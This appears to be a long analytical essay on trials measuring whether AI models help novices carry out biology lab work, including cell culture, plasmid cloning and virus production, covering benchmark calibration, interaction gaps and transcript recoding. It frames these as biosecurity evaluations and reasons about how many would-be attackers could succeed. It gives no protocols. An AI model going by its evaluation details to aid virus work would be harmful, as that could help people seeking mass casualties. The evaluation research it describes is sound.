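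Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that people overrate manual skill as an obstacle. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, whereas diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. The cell culture results support their estimate for basic techniques. But 93% of the internet arm failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks, so learning separate techniques is evidently not enough for most beginners to complete the whole sequence.

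Benchmark scores may also be a poor guide to the part of laboratory work that people do on a computer. The models had high scores on a cloning benchmark, yet cloning was the only individual task on which the model arm did worse. A benchmark question usually contains all the information required to answer it, while a novice using a model may paste in the wrong file or leave out an important detail.

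Models do worse when the questions are closer to real work. The drop in accuracy that Laurent and colleagues found on their revised benchmark came partly from tasks that require the model to find information or work with files. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, points out that benchmarks built from charts and images in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. In the company's new test, BioBasicsBench, models instead have to interpret raw data from 100 routine tasks.

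### Novices' difficulty in using the models

Another possibility is that the models could have provided the necessary information, but the novices couldn't elicit it. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know the right terms, what to ask next or when an answer is wrong. Novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues likewise often scored below the models alone.

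Participants in the laboratory trial sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but individual totals ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. About 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph of their cells or of an unfamiliar machine might have got them better advice. The true figure may be lower, because the researchers could count uploads only to OpenAI's and Google's models and so missed anyone who sent photographs only to Anthropic's Claude.

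Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that heavier users of the models did better in cell culture, the only task with enough successes to examine. The odds ratio was 1.39 for text use (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73) and 0.95 for images (0.59 to 1.52). Nor did people with more previous experience of language models clearly benefit more from access. If skill with the models was the main obstacle, one might expect heavier users to have done better.

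This is weak evidence against the explanation because the intervals are wide and the amount of text a person exchanges with a model is a poor measure of how well they use it. People who are stuck may also ask more questions, which would hide any benefit of asking. A better test would randomly assign some participants in the model arm to much longer training, including practice with photographs and laboratory equipment.

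Participants' opinions don't settle the matter either. Between the second and eighth weeks, the model arm came to think that the models helped less, while the internet arm became more convinced that models would have helped them. The model arm could have been disappointed because the models gave wrong answers or because participants asked poor questions, and a beginner would struggle to tell the difference.

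Righetti concludes in the METR essay that a trial measures the combined effect of the model's ability and the participants' skill in using it, so it may underestimate what people could achieve after months of practice or with tools that other companies build on top of the model.

### Too few successes to detect a moderate effect

The third explanation is low statistical power. Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, far fewer than the organisers had planned for. At the internet arm's success rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Two more successes in the model arm would have put it ahead of the internet arm, at 7.8% against 6.6%.

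Whether the trial rules out the forecast uplift depends on whether uplift is measured as a difference or a ratio. The confidence interval for the difference ends at 6.9 percentage points, which excludes the 15-point gain that the median forecasts implied. The interval for the risk ratio runs up to 2.62, so it doesn't exclude the forecast ratio of 2.25. These results are compatible because the internet arm's success rate was lower than expected, at 6.6%, so doubling it would add only 6.6 points. The trial is therefore more reassuring about how many more people could succeed than about how much models multiply a novice's chances.

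For cloning, the trial was large enough to detect the 27-point gain that the organisers had assumed, but it didn't find one. The interval for the difference has an upper limit of about 9 points, so low numbers can't explain the result. This is the most informative result for checking benchmarks, because the models had scored well on questions about the same kind of work.

The successes were also concentrated among a few people. If passing one task were unrelated to passing another, about 1% of the internet arm would have completed all three core tasks, based on the arm's pass rate for each, but 6.6% did. The requirement to do cell culture before virus production explains only part of this. Talent probably explains another part, as participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a nonverbal reasoning test had 1.9 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture. The primary outcome may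 therefore have depended on which arm a few able people happened to be in. Hong and colleagues gave the reasoning test at the end of the study, and the two arms' average scores were similar. Organisers of a future trial could give it at the start and use the scores to balance the arms.

### The Los Alamos pilot

A much smaller trial had the opposite problem, a task that was too easy. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had never worked in a wet lab. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's ChatGPT o1, and the other five could use the internet but no AI. Their task was to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein, which takes about three days.

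On the first attempt, three of the five people in the ChatGPT group finished, compared with one of the five in the internet group. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people in the ChatGPT group and three in the internet group had finished. Laboratory analysis then confirmed the protein in samples from three people in the ChatGPT group and two in the internet group.

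An expert helped anyone who got stuck, which probably raised success in both groups and makes it harder to tell what ChatGPT contributed. The pilot's results are therefore consistent with some uplift but can't establish it. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that too many people succeeded without AI for the task to be very informative. For a given odds ratio, a trial is most likely to detect a difference when around half of the participants succeed, as they did in Active Site's cell culture task.

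The team recommends dividing the work into segments and letting participants attempt each one even if they failed the one before. But in the 2025 trial, only people who had succeeded at cell culture could try to produce a virus, so the model arm's advantage in the first task may have contributed to its advantage in the second.

Watching the participants was more informative than counting successes. In an early version of the study, volunteers used a ChatGPT model that could see and speak, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to avoid this mistake, but its long answers slowed people down. Neither problem would lower a model's score on a multiple-choice test. Romero-Severson and colleagues want researchers to turn such observations from large trials into automated tests, similar to SecureBio's correlates of uplift.

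No one appears to have published a repeat of either trial with 2026 models. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still expected such studies and thought they might find greater uplift. Among forecasters who had seen the 2025 results, the median prediction for the model arm was 7% if Active Site repeated its trial in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030. These forecasters had been too optimistic about the first trial, but benchmark scores have usually risen faster than forecasters expected.

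### Whether to study novices or experts

Some critics think both trials studied the wrong people. Trained biologists know what to ask a model and can recognise a bad answer, so they are likely to benefit from better models before novices do. By the time a trial shows that novices can make a virus with a model's help, people with more training may have had dangerous help for years. Past attackers also had expertise. People with graduate degrees led the biological weapons programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and a senior US biodefence researcher probably sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

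The usual reply is that there are far more novices than experts. Suppose one person in a million would try to kill millions of people if they could. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with biology doctorates. On these figures, novices pose the greater risk unless an expert is more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice.

A successful attacker might well be an expert. Suppose that 300 novices and an average of 0.2 experts attempt an attack. If one novice in 10,000 would succeed and one expert in five, the expected number of successful attackers is 0.03 among novices and 0.04 among experts. Which group poses the greater risk therefore depends on how often novices succeed, which trials like these partly measure. If models raised the novices' chance from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, novices would account for most of the risk. Trials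 with experts could give an earlier warning, but they can't replace trials with novices.

Trials with experts are also harder to run. Righetti notes in the METR essay that experts are difficult to recruit and that success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure. He wants researchers to start testing designs now. Experts also differ from one another more than novices do. Researchers can address this by comparing each expert's performance on one task with the model and on a similar task without it. This works only if the two tasks are equally difficult.

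The choice of participants also affects calibration. Benchmark questions are closer to what a specialist would ask a model than to what a novice would ask, so scores may predict uplift better for specialists. Evaluators would need to compare scores with trial results separately for each group, but there appears to be no published wet-lab trial with specialists.

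## Measuring the gap between a model alone and a person using it

The 2025 laboratory trial couldn't show whether the models lacked the knowledge that novices needed or the novices failed to get it out of them. To separate these explanations, researchers can score the model alone on the same tasks that people attempt with its help. Hong and colleagues had no such score because a chatbot can't do physical lab work. Researchers can get a model-only score for work done entirely on a computer, such as answering technical questions or writing code to process DNA sequences.

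### Three scores on the same tasks

The interaction gap is the model-alone score minus the assisted score. Write m for the model-alone score and, as before, a for the assisted score and c for the control score. Then

interaction gap = m − a

Adding the uplift, a − c, gives m − c, the model's lead over people who work without it. Captured gain is the share of that lead that appears in people's own results:

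captured gain = (a − c) / (m − c)

In an earlier example, controls score 10%, the model alone 60% and people with the model 30%, so the interaction gap is 30 points and the captured gain is 40%. If captured gain stayed near 40% across models, evaluators could predict a new model's uplift without running a trial by multiplying its lead over controls by 0.4.

The calculation assumes that the model-alone and assisted scores differ only because a person is involved. Both scores must therefore use the same questions, marking rule, model version and tools. If people could search the web and the model alone could not, the gap might be small only because searching helped them.

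### Novices on eight biology task sets

Zhang and colleagues, a team from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, compared how novices using models, novices working without them and models alone performed on eight sets of biology tasks. Ten people, most with degrees in subjects such as English, psychology and film, spent two months on the knowledge questions. They had up to 90 minutes for each question on the Virology Capabilities Test and similar tests, and up to six hours for the hardest written problems. The 47 participants who could program did the coding and design tasks and had up to 13 hours for the longest.

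People in the assisted condition could switch between several models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. They could also use Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report. Every half hour, everyone recorded their best guess and their confidence in it.

Assisted novices outscored controls on seven of the eight task sets. After statistical adjustment, accuracy across all tasks was about 5% for controls and just over 17% for assisted novices. The odds ratio was 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The paper's abstract describes this as "4.16 times more accurate", but accuracy was only about 3.4 times as high. Scale AI adds that the advantage often grew as people spent longer on a task.

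On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, above the experts' 22.2%. Novices with models also beat the experts on a similar test about handling human pathogens, by 41.3% to 31.0%. The experts had at most 30 minutes per question, so these results don't show that novices with models would beat experts given the same amount of time.

The table compares assisted novices with models alone on four of the task sets. Humanity's Last Exam is a general test of very hard academic questions.

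| Task set | Novices with models | Models alone | Interaction gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% | 24 points |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% | 18 points |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) | about 0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) | −7 points |

The negative gap on Humanity's Last Exam is weak evidence that people improved on the models. Participants attempted only 18 of its questions, so the participants' 27.8% is five right answers and the best model's score is about four. A few people found questions from this exam posted online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. On the pathogen test, the assisted novices matched the average model, so they may well have scored below the best one.

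Long-Form Virology, a multi-step design exercise, was the one task set on which assisted novices did no better than controls (53.4% against 58.2%, a difference that chance could explain). Zhang and colleagues suspect that they made the models less useful by giving both groups the key scientific paper. An interaction gap is also hard to calculate for this exercise, because the models working alone didn't receive the paper and two of the four scored zero after refusing most or all of the prompts. The instructions for people also left out a required part of the final step, so graders marked them on seven criteria for that step and the models on ten.

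Even on the knowledge questions, the conditions weren't equal. The models working alone generally had one attempt at each question and no worked examples, while the novices had up to 90 minutes, several models and the web. A model with the same time and tools would probably have scored higher, which would make the interaction gap larger. On the other hand, the novices on the written tasks earned an hourly wage with no bonus for right answers, so a determined attacker might try harder and get more out of the models.

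### Exam questions with a chatbot

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) had far more participants and used ordinary exam questions instead of biology. Its two models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, date from 2024, so its scores don't describe current systems. It is still valuable because it measured all three scores on each of 396 questions and kept the conversations.

The questions came from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, and covered mathematics at three levels, physics and moral judgement. The main study recruited 650 people online. Each person answered three questions alone and nine with one of the two models, and earned ten cents for every right answer. Some used the chatbot right away, while others first had to answer by themselves. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to simulate someone who has a question in mind rather than on the screen.

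Chang and colleagues ran each model alone 50 times per question, in two ways. In one, the model had to reply with just the letter of its answer, as in many standard benchmarks. In the other, it could answer freely, and a second model then picked out its choice. They set the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, to the same value as in the human study.

The letter-only scores differed from the scores of people using the same model by an average of 21 percentage points across the ten combinations of subject and model. When the models could answer freely, the average error fell to 10 points, so about half of the original error came from poor test design rather than from how people use chatbots. In high-school mathematics, for example, GPT-4o scored 49% when it had to give a letter immediately and 85% when it could work through the problem, while people who used it scored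 70%. The interaction gap was therefore −21 points or +15, depending on how the evaluators ran the model.

Predictions for individual questions were worse. The correlation between the model's accuracy on a question and assisted people's accuracy on it was about 0.45. If assisted people had performed just like the model, the correlation would have been about 0.9, falling short of 1 only because of chance variation. The correlation between the model's accuracy and people's improvement over working alone was only about 0.26, which accounts for about 7% of the variation in improvement. Adding people's unaided accuracy to the prediction raised the correlation with assisted accuracy, but only to between 0.55 and 0.63.

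The benchmark put the two models in the right order but greatly overstated the difference in uplift between them. GPT-4o led Llama by 25 points when each worked alone, but by only 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot and 5 among those who answered by themselves first.

### How much of the available gain people captured

Both studies report enough figures to calculate captured gain for some task sets. The exam rows in the table cover people who went straight to the chatbot and models that could answer freely.

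| Task set and study | Model | Control | Assisted | Model alone | Captured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pathogens (Zhang and colleagues) | Several | 10.4% | 41.3% | 41.1% | 101% |
| High-school maths (Chang and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 41% | 70% | 85% | 66% |
| College maths (Chang and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 28% | 52% | 73% | 53% |
| Physics (Chang and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 55% | 84% | 97% | 69% |
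| Physics (Chang and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 67% | 62% | 131% |

A captured gain above 100% means people with the model did better than the model alone. The 131% for Llama comes from people who knew some physics and could improve on a weak model's answers, although the 5-point difference between 67% and 62% could be due to chance.

The biology study also allows rougher estimates. When a model alone outscores the people using it, captured gain falls as the control score rises, so it can't exceed the assisted score divided by the model-alone score. That limit is 51% on the molecular biology test and 70% on LAB-Bench. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled about a third of participants' messages, so its 37.6% on the full Virology Capabilities Test can serve as the model-alone score for that test. Captured gain is then (27.7 − 5.1) / (37.6 − 5.1), or about 70%. This is approximate because participants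 saw 60 of the questions and used other models too.

GPT-4o's three values look similar but are imprecise. If we use Chang and colleagues' standard errors and treat the errors in the three scores as independent, the 95% interval is roughly 45% to 86% for high-school maths and 15% to 92% for college maths. GPT-4o's captured gain could therefore be constant at about two thirds, or it could differ greatly between subjects. The data don't justify applying the same fraction to other models, since the values for Llama in physics and for the biology models on the pathogen test are much higher.

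Captured gain also becomes meaningless when the model is no better than people alone. On moral questions, people scored 79% alone and 72% with Llama, while Llama alone scored 49%. The formula divides −7 by −30, giving a captured gain of 23% even though people did worse with the model. When the model's lead is small but positive, small errors can produce very large values. With GPT-4o's letter-only score, captured gain in high-school maths would be about 360%. Researchers should calculate the ratio only when the model has a clear lead.

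### Medical self-assessment and earlier experiments

A randomised medical trial at the University of Oxford provides a more extreme example. Bean and colleagues gave members of the public descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used a language model, while controls used whatever sources they would normally use at home. The models alone named a relevant condition in the great majority of cases. People who used those models did no better than the controls, so their captured gain was about zero or below.

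That trial used chatbots from the same generation as GPT-4o. Participants had to decide which symptoms to mention; they did not get a finished question, as they would in an exam. In this respect they were more like a novice whose experiment has failed than someone answering a benchmark question. Both the Oxford team and Chang and colleagues also tried replacing the human users with simulated ones.

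*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of many experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

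Many of those experiments involved older systems that gave a single recommendation, such as whether an image was fake. A conversation with a chatbot gives people more ways to help or hinder. But the exam study fits the same pattern, since people improved on Llama more often than on GPT-4o.

### Why people score below or above the model

A little algebra separates the causes. Let q be the probability that the model gives the person the right answer at some point in their conversation. Let r be the probability that the person then submits it, and f the probability that the person submits the right answer when the model hasn't given it. The assisted score is

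a = qr + (1 − q)f

and the interaction gap is

m − a = (m − q) + q(1 − r) − (1 − q)f

The term m − q is the accuracy lost because people prompt the model differently from the benchmark. The term q(1 − r) is the loss when people reject right answers, and (1 − q)f is what people contribute themselves. For example, suppose m is 85%, and take invented values of 75% for q, 90% for r and 10% for f. People lose 10 points through their prompts and 7.5 by rejecting right answers, and add 2.5 themselves. The gap is 15 points, the same as for GPT-4o in high-school maths.

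**Incomplete prompts.** Chang and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the conversations. Only 34% followed the pattern that a benchmark assumes, in which the person restates the question almost exactly, gets an answer and submits it. More than 300 conversations ended with a wrong answer even though GPT-4o alone had answered the question correctly all 50 times. In 43% of these, the model never gave a clear answer, and in 21% it gave a wrong one. People had often asked a related but vaguer question, or left out information that the problem required.

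The ban on pasting probably made this worse than it would be for someone with a written question. Participants in the biology study sometimes pasted in the questions, but they could still leave out the rules. One complained that a model looked for the best answer instead of all the possible ones, and exact-match scoring gives no credit for a partial answer. This doesn't happen in an automated test because the prompt always includes the format instructions, so part of the interaction gap on such tests may have little to do with biology.

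**Distrust of right answers.** In the other 36% of those failed GPT-4o conversations, the model gave the right answer and the person submitted a different one. For Llama, this happened in 23% of 116 conversations. Incomplete prompts therefore caused more failures than distrust did, at least on questions that the models could reliably answer alone.

In the biology study, 83% of assisted participants described checking the models' answers, and about half were unsure which model to trust when comparing answers. Checking can be reasonable, as when one participant noticed that Claude and Gemini gave conflicting answers about whether water was suitable for a laboratory step and looked for outside evidence. But Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, as one would expect when the models are much more accurate than their users. This is only a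 correlation, and people may have deferred more on questions where the models were obviously right.

**Trust in the model's wrong answers** reduces uplift without widening the interaction gap, because the person and the model make the same mistake. People who first answered the exam questions alone changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones after using the chatbot, and 54% of their wrong answers to right ones. People can therefore achieve a high captured gain while often copying the model blindly, which works well only while the model is usually right.

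Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in the biology study. Assisted novices who said they were 100% sure were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for controls. People also seem to misjudge what helps them. Only 12% named error detection as the most useful kind of help, yet participants corrected major errors much more often when they had models, according to an automated analysis of their notes. That increase has a very wide confidence interval, from 6 to 67 percentage points.

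Users can make the interaction gap negative, doing better than the model alone, by prompting it better than the benchmark does or by spotting its mistakes. Chang and colleagues examined questions that a model alone got right less than 10% of the time but that people answered correctly when using it. In nearly half of these conversations, the model gave the right answer, which suggests the person's prompts helped it. In the rest, the person reached the right answer although the model hadn't given it.

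### Which causes shrink as models improve

As models improve, people's own contribution should shrink first, because a better model leaves fewer mistakes for them to correct. With Llama, assisted people did better than the model alone on 44% of questions and worse on 39%. With GPT-4o, they did better on 15% and worse on 57%. So a stronger model can widen the interaction gap even while it increases uplift.

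Losses from incomplete prompts will probably shrink too, though less predictably. A model can ask for missing information, or read a file or photograph that the user would have described badly. In the failed conversations about questions that the models could answer alone, GPT-4o gave a wrong answer 21% of the time, against 43% for Llama, and more often gave no clear answer. This is better for a novice, who can ask again after an unclear answer but may never notice a wrong one. Even a very good model can't use an observation if the novice doesn't know it is important and the model doesn't ask about it.

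People's trust in wrong answers should do less damage as models make fewer errors. But the remaining errors may be harder to spot, and people who have seen a model succeed many times may stop looking for them.

Distrust won't necessarily shrink as models improve. In the invented example, suppose a new model raises m from 85% to 98% and q from 75% to 93%, while people still reject one right answer in ten. The loss from prompts halves to 5 points, but the loss from distrust grows from 7.5 to 9.3 points because there are more right answers to reject. The gap falls only from 15 points to 13.6. If people reject one right answer in fifty, it falls to about 6. Zhang and colleagues expect this kind of under-reliance to become more common and more harmful if models keep overtaking people.

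Training might help, but Righetti's essay for METR lists teaching novices to get the most out of new models as an unsolved problem for trial organisers. A simple experiment would be to tell a random half of the assisted participants how the model compares with experts on similar questions. If that half scored higher than the other, distrust would explain part of the gap, and a trial with uninformed novices would underestimate what novices could do once the model's reputation spread.

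Agents may remove much of the gap on computer tasks. When an agent reads the files, does the work and returns a finished result, the user has fewer chances to leave something out or overrule a correct step, so the model-alone score may be a good estimate of the assisted score. But in a laboratory, a novice still has to notice what went wrong, describe it and carry out the advice by hand.

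## Using trial transcripts to find where the model's help failed

The 2025 laboratory trial has no model-alone score for its tasks as a whole. But before novices touch any equipment, they make many decisions, such as which materials to use and which method to follow. Many of these decisions have a right answer, so researchers can check the model's advice on them. If a model does well on a benchmark but its users fail in the laboratory, the trial's records can show whether the users got bad advice, ignored good advice, or followed good advice and then made a mistake by hand.

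The transcripts are very long. The 77 people in the model arm would have written about 65,000 prompts, at an average of 23 a day over about 37 sessions. In his essay for METR, Righetti asks how researchers are supposed to spot models' wrong advice in hundreds of pages. They could pick a few important decisions and read only the conversations that led up to them.

### Coding a trial by decisions

Coding means sorting each participant's behaviour into categories by a written rule. To explain a disagreement between a test and a trial, researchers can proceed in four steps:

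1. **Split the task into decisions.** The useful ones are those where a wrong choice makes success impossible, however well the person works afterwards.
2. **Code each participant's choice.** Laboratory notebooks are the best source because they record what people did, which may differ from what they planned or ordered.
3. **Find the advice.** Researchers search the transcript for what the model recommended before the participant acted. They note whether the participant asked at all, what information the prompt contained, and whether the participant followed the reply.
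4. **Look for a benchmark question about the same decision.** If the model answers such a question correctly but gave novices wrong advice, the way novices asked is a likely cause. If no such question exists, the benchmark score said little about this decision in the first place.

The third step matters most for calibration, because different failures call for different tests.

| What the records show | Likely problem | Automated test that could detect it |
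|---|---|---|
| The participant never asked | The novice didn't realise there was a choice to make | Does the model raise the issue unprompted? |
| A complete question got a wrong answer | The model's knowledge or reasoning | An ordinary benchmark question |
| A vague question got a wrong or unclear answer | The model copes badly with poor prompts | The same question in novices' own words |
| The participant got the right answer and did something else | Trust or understanding | None without a user |
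| The participant followed the right answer and failed | Manual skill, or advice about a later step | None for the manual part |

Hong and colleagues already divided each task into steps, but most of the steps record how far a participant got. For cloning, they include starting the task, requesting materials, requesting the correct materials and submitting a product for DNA sequencing. Knowing where a participant stopped doesn't show which row of the table they belong in.

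### The SecureBio and RAND reanalysis

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and the research institute RAND, examined one decision in the cloning task. Participants had to build two plasmids, which are small circles of DNA, from a bank of 17 ready-made fragments. Before starting the lab work, they had to work out from the DNA sequences which fragments to combine and choose a method for joining them.

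The analysts started there because nobody could succeed later with the wrong fragments, a model with enough context ought to give the right answer, and the outcome was fairly easy to verify from the notebooks.

According to the original coding, 60 of the 77 people in the model arm requested materials, and 56 of them requested the correct ones. Only 12 finished the task, so it looked as if 44 people had chosen correctly and then failed at the laboratory work. This suggested that the main obstacle was a lack of manual skill.

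However, many of the 56 had requested incorrect fragments along with the correct ones. Under such a rule, a participant who requested the entire bank could have passed. Rodriguez and colleagues instead used the notebooks to code which fragments each person combined in their last attempt before they gave up or the trial ended. By this measure, 27 people had used a wrong combination, including the four identified in the original coding. Another four had the right fragments but used the wrong method.

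| Model arm, cloning task | Original coding | Recoding |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right fragments | 56 | 33 |
| Also used the right method | not a separate step | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those who had chosen correctly | 21% (12 of 56) | 41% (12 of 29) |

The recoding changes the explanation for most of the failures. Forty-eight people requested materials but didn't finish. The original coding attributed four of these failures to a wrong choice and 44 to something later. After the recoding, 31 of the 48 had a design that could not have worked, and 17 had a workable design but still failed. Another 17 people never requested materials, so neither wrong fragments nor poor technique can explain their results.

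The trial's other data support the idea that manual skill was less of a barrier than it first seemed. Hong and colleagues also recorded who produced at least one plasmid with no more than ten mutations. In the model arm, 22 people did, almost twice as many as completed the task. These people had managed the physical work at least once. Some may have failed to finish because they made a wrong choice for the other plasmid, although small errors in the DNA or a lack of time could also have stopped them.

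### From wrong choices to wrong advice

A wrong choice in a notebook doesn't prove that a model recommended it, because the participant may have guessed or misread a correct reply. The evidence against the models comes from the transcripts, in which Rodriguez and colleagues found frequent incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues had noticed the same problem with cloning, although participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture. General instructions for growing cells are much the same for everyone, whereas choosing fragments for cloning requires the model to analyse the novice's particular sequences.

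An explanation based on wrong advice must also account for the comparison with the internet arm, where 14 of 76 people completed the cloning task without a model. If half of the people in each arm ended up with unworkable designs, the models would have failed to solve a problem that novices had anyway, and a better model could provide uplift by solving it. If far fewer people in the internet arm ended up with unworkable designs, the models would have been misleading people, and some participants would have done better without them.

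Hong and colleagues found that the two arms requested correct materials at similar rates, which fits the first possibility better. But they counted a request as correct under the lenient rule that the reanalysis rejected. Applying the stricter rule to the internet arm's notebooks would settle the question without new participants.

### Why the 41% may be too high

Rodriguez and colleagues say that success at the hands-on step could be "as high as 41%", and acknowledge that nobody can tell whether the people with unworkable designs would have failed at the bench anyway. A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let h be the share of those 31 people who would have succeeded if they had chosen correctly. The success rate for everyone who requested materials would then have been

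(12 + 31h) / 60.

The result is 41% if h is also 41%, 30% if only 20% of them would have succeeded, and 20% if none would have.

The people who chose correctly were probably more able on average. Comparing DNA sequences takes careful reasoning, and reasoning ability also predicted success at cell culture. So h is probably below 41%, though 41% is not a strict maximum, since people who are bad at analysing sequences could in principle be better at the manual work. The estimate is also subject to chance. With 12 successes among 29 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 59%.

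Researchers could narrow this down with data from the same trial. If people with unworkable cloning designs did as well at cell culture as people with workable ones, the two groups probably had similar manual skill, and 41% would be a reasonable estimate for both. A future trial could test this directly by giving a random half of the participants the correct fragments and method at the start. Their success rate would measure the hands-on step without selection by ability.

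Another problem is that coding people's choices from their last attempt makes the 41% too high, because it counts some manual failures as wrong choices. Participants received sequencing results within a day and could try again, so those who failed had a reason to change something, while those who succeeded did not. Someone who began with the right fragments, made a manual error and then switched to the wrong fragments is counted as having chosen wrongly.

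The rule can also err in the other direction. A participant who spent seven weeks on a wrong combination and found the right one in the eighth counts as having chosen correctly, but may have failed only because time ran out. Coding every attempt with its date would show how often each kind of error happened.

### Replaying the prompts to newer models

Once researchers know which advice was wrong, they can check whether newer models still give it. In a transcript replay, they send the participants' original prompts to a newer model and compare its answers with the older model's. A program can grade decisions like the choice of fragments, because the right combination is known. If the older model is still available, researchers should send it the same prompts again. Its answers may differ from those in the trial by chance, or because the chat website gave it different instructions or tools,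 and without this check researchers could mistake such differences for progress.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models do not. When advising on cloning, the older models recommended the wrong fragments and the wrong assembly method, while newer ones could get both right. The older models were also much less robust to poor prompts.

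The result about poor prompts is more useful for calibration, because an ordinary benchmark can't detect that kind of progress. Suppose two models both answer 90% of well-written questions about cloning correctly, but when novices leave out details or use the wrong terms, one model still gets 80% right and the other only 40%. The benchmark gives the models the same score, but a novice would get correct advice twice as often from the first, so the benchmark would fail the Prentice criteria.

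Researchers should report replay results separately for good and poor prompts, and grade the prompts without looking at the models' answers. Otherwise they may call a prompt poor because the answer was bad. They also need a rule for prompts that no model could answer. If a novice asks which fragments to use but doesn't supply the sequences, the best reply is to ask for them. A program that checks only for the right combination would count this reply as a failure and pass a model that guessed correctly.

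### What a replay can't show

A replay keeps the participant's messages fixed, although a different reply would have led to a different next question. Suppose the older model recommended the wrong fragments and the participant then asked how much of each to use. If the newer model recommends other fragments, that question no longer makes sense. Participants often worked through a problem over many messages, so most of the transcript may become unusable after the models first disagree.

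Researchers can deal with this in two ways, each with a drawback. They can replay only the first prompt about a decision, which avoids the problem but ignores anything the user might have learned or clarified later. Or they can leave the older model's replies in the conversation and ask the newer model to continue from a given point. This shows whether the newer model would notice and correct an earlier mistake, but it also makes that model start from errors it might never have made, so the result can underestimate how well a fresh conversation would have gone.

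Replay also can't test a newer model on questions that nobody asked. Many participants never uploaded a photograph, so a newer model has no picture of their cells to examine. Files uploaded to Claude, which generated about a quarter of the models' text, may also be missing. People may also use newer systems differently. Instead of describing a sequence in a chat window, they might give an agent the whole folder and ask it to plan the experiment.

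Publishing a replay can spoil the test for later models. Rodriguez and colleagues included the correct combinations in their post, so training data with web pages from after November 2026 could contain the answer. Evaluators who want to keep using this decision will need to change the sequences or write a new problem of the same kind.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same AI training program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast.

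That figure includes everything a replay leaves out, such as follow-up questions, misplaced trust and changes of plan. But it compares two models, so it doesn't measure uplift over working without AI. A laboratory version of the trial would also take far longer than a day. A replay can help researchers decide where such a trial is worth running. If the newer model's advice differs from the older one's on only one decision, a short trial of that decision would be more informative than another eight-week trial of the whole sequence.

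### Coding after the result is known

The analysts knew how the trial had turned out before they chose what to recode. Anyone who looks for reasons behind a disappointing result will probably find some, and a different team might have picked a decision where the models gave good advice and people still failed. Model errors were also unusually likely to turn up in cloning, because it depends so heavily on sequence analysis. The recoding doesn't show how much wrong advice mattered in other tasks, such as virus production, where most participants also failed.

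SecureBio had also taken a position on the question. Nine days before the reanalysis appeared, Jia and colleagues argued on SecureBio's website that people overrate lack of laboratory experience as a barrier. Nelly Mak co-wrote both pieces and had commented on a draft of the original trial paper. Another of the analysts, Jon Sanders, had helped with the trial's design or operations. These connections gave the team a good understanding of the data, but they also make an independent check more valuable.

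The central finding is fairly resistant to bias because it depends on which fragments a participant wrote down, and two people reading the same notebook should usually agree on that. Judging whether a model's advice was misleading or a prompt was poor leaves much more room for interpretation.

Future trials could avoid most of these problems by listing the important decisions and writing the coding rules before anyone sees the results. Two coders, working independently and without knowing which participants succeeded, would then apply the same rules to both arms and report how often they agreed. An observer in the laboratory could record what notebooks omit, as Romero-Severson and colleagues did in the Los Alamos pilot.

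### Turning a mistake into a test question

Some existing tests involve decisions similar to the one that went wrong. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* introduces ABC-Bench, in which models design DNA fragments that can be assembled. This is related to choosing fragments from a bank, but the model receives a precise specification instead of a novice's description. A high score would show that a model can do this kind of sequence analysis, but not whether a beginner could benefit from it.

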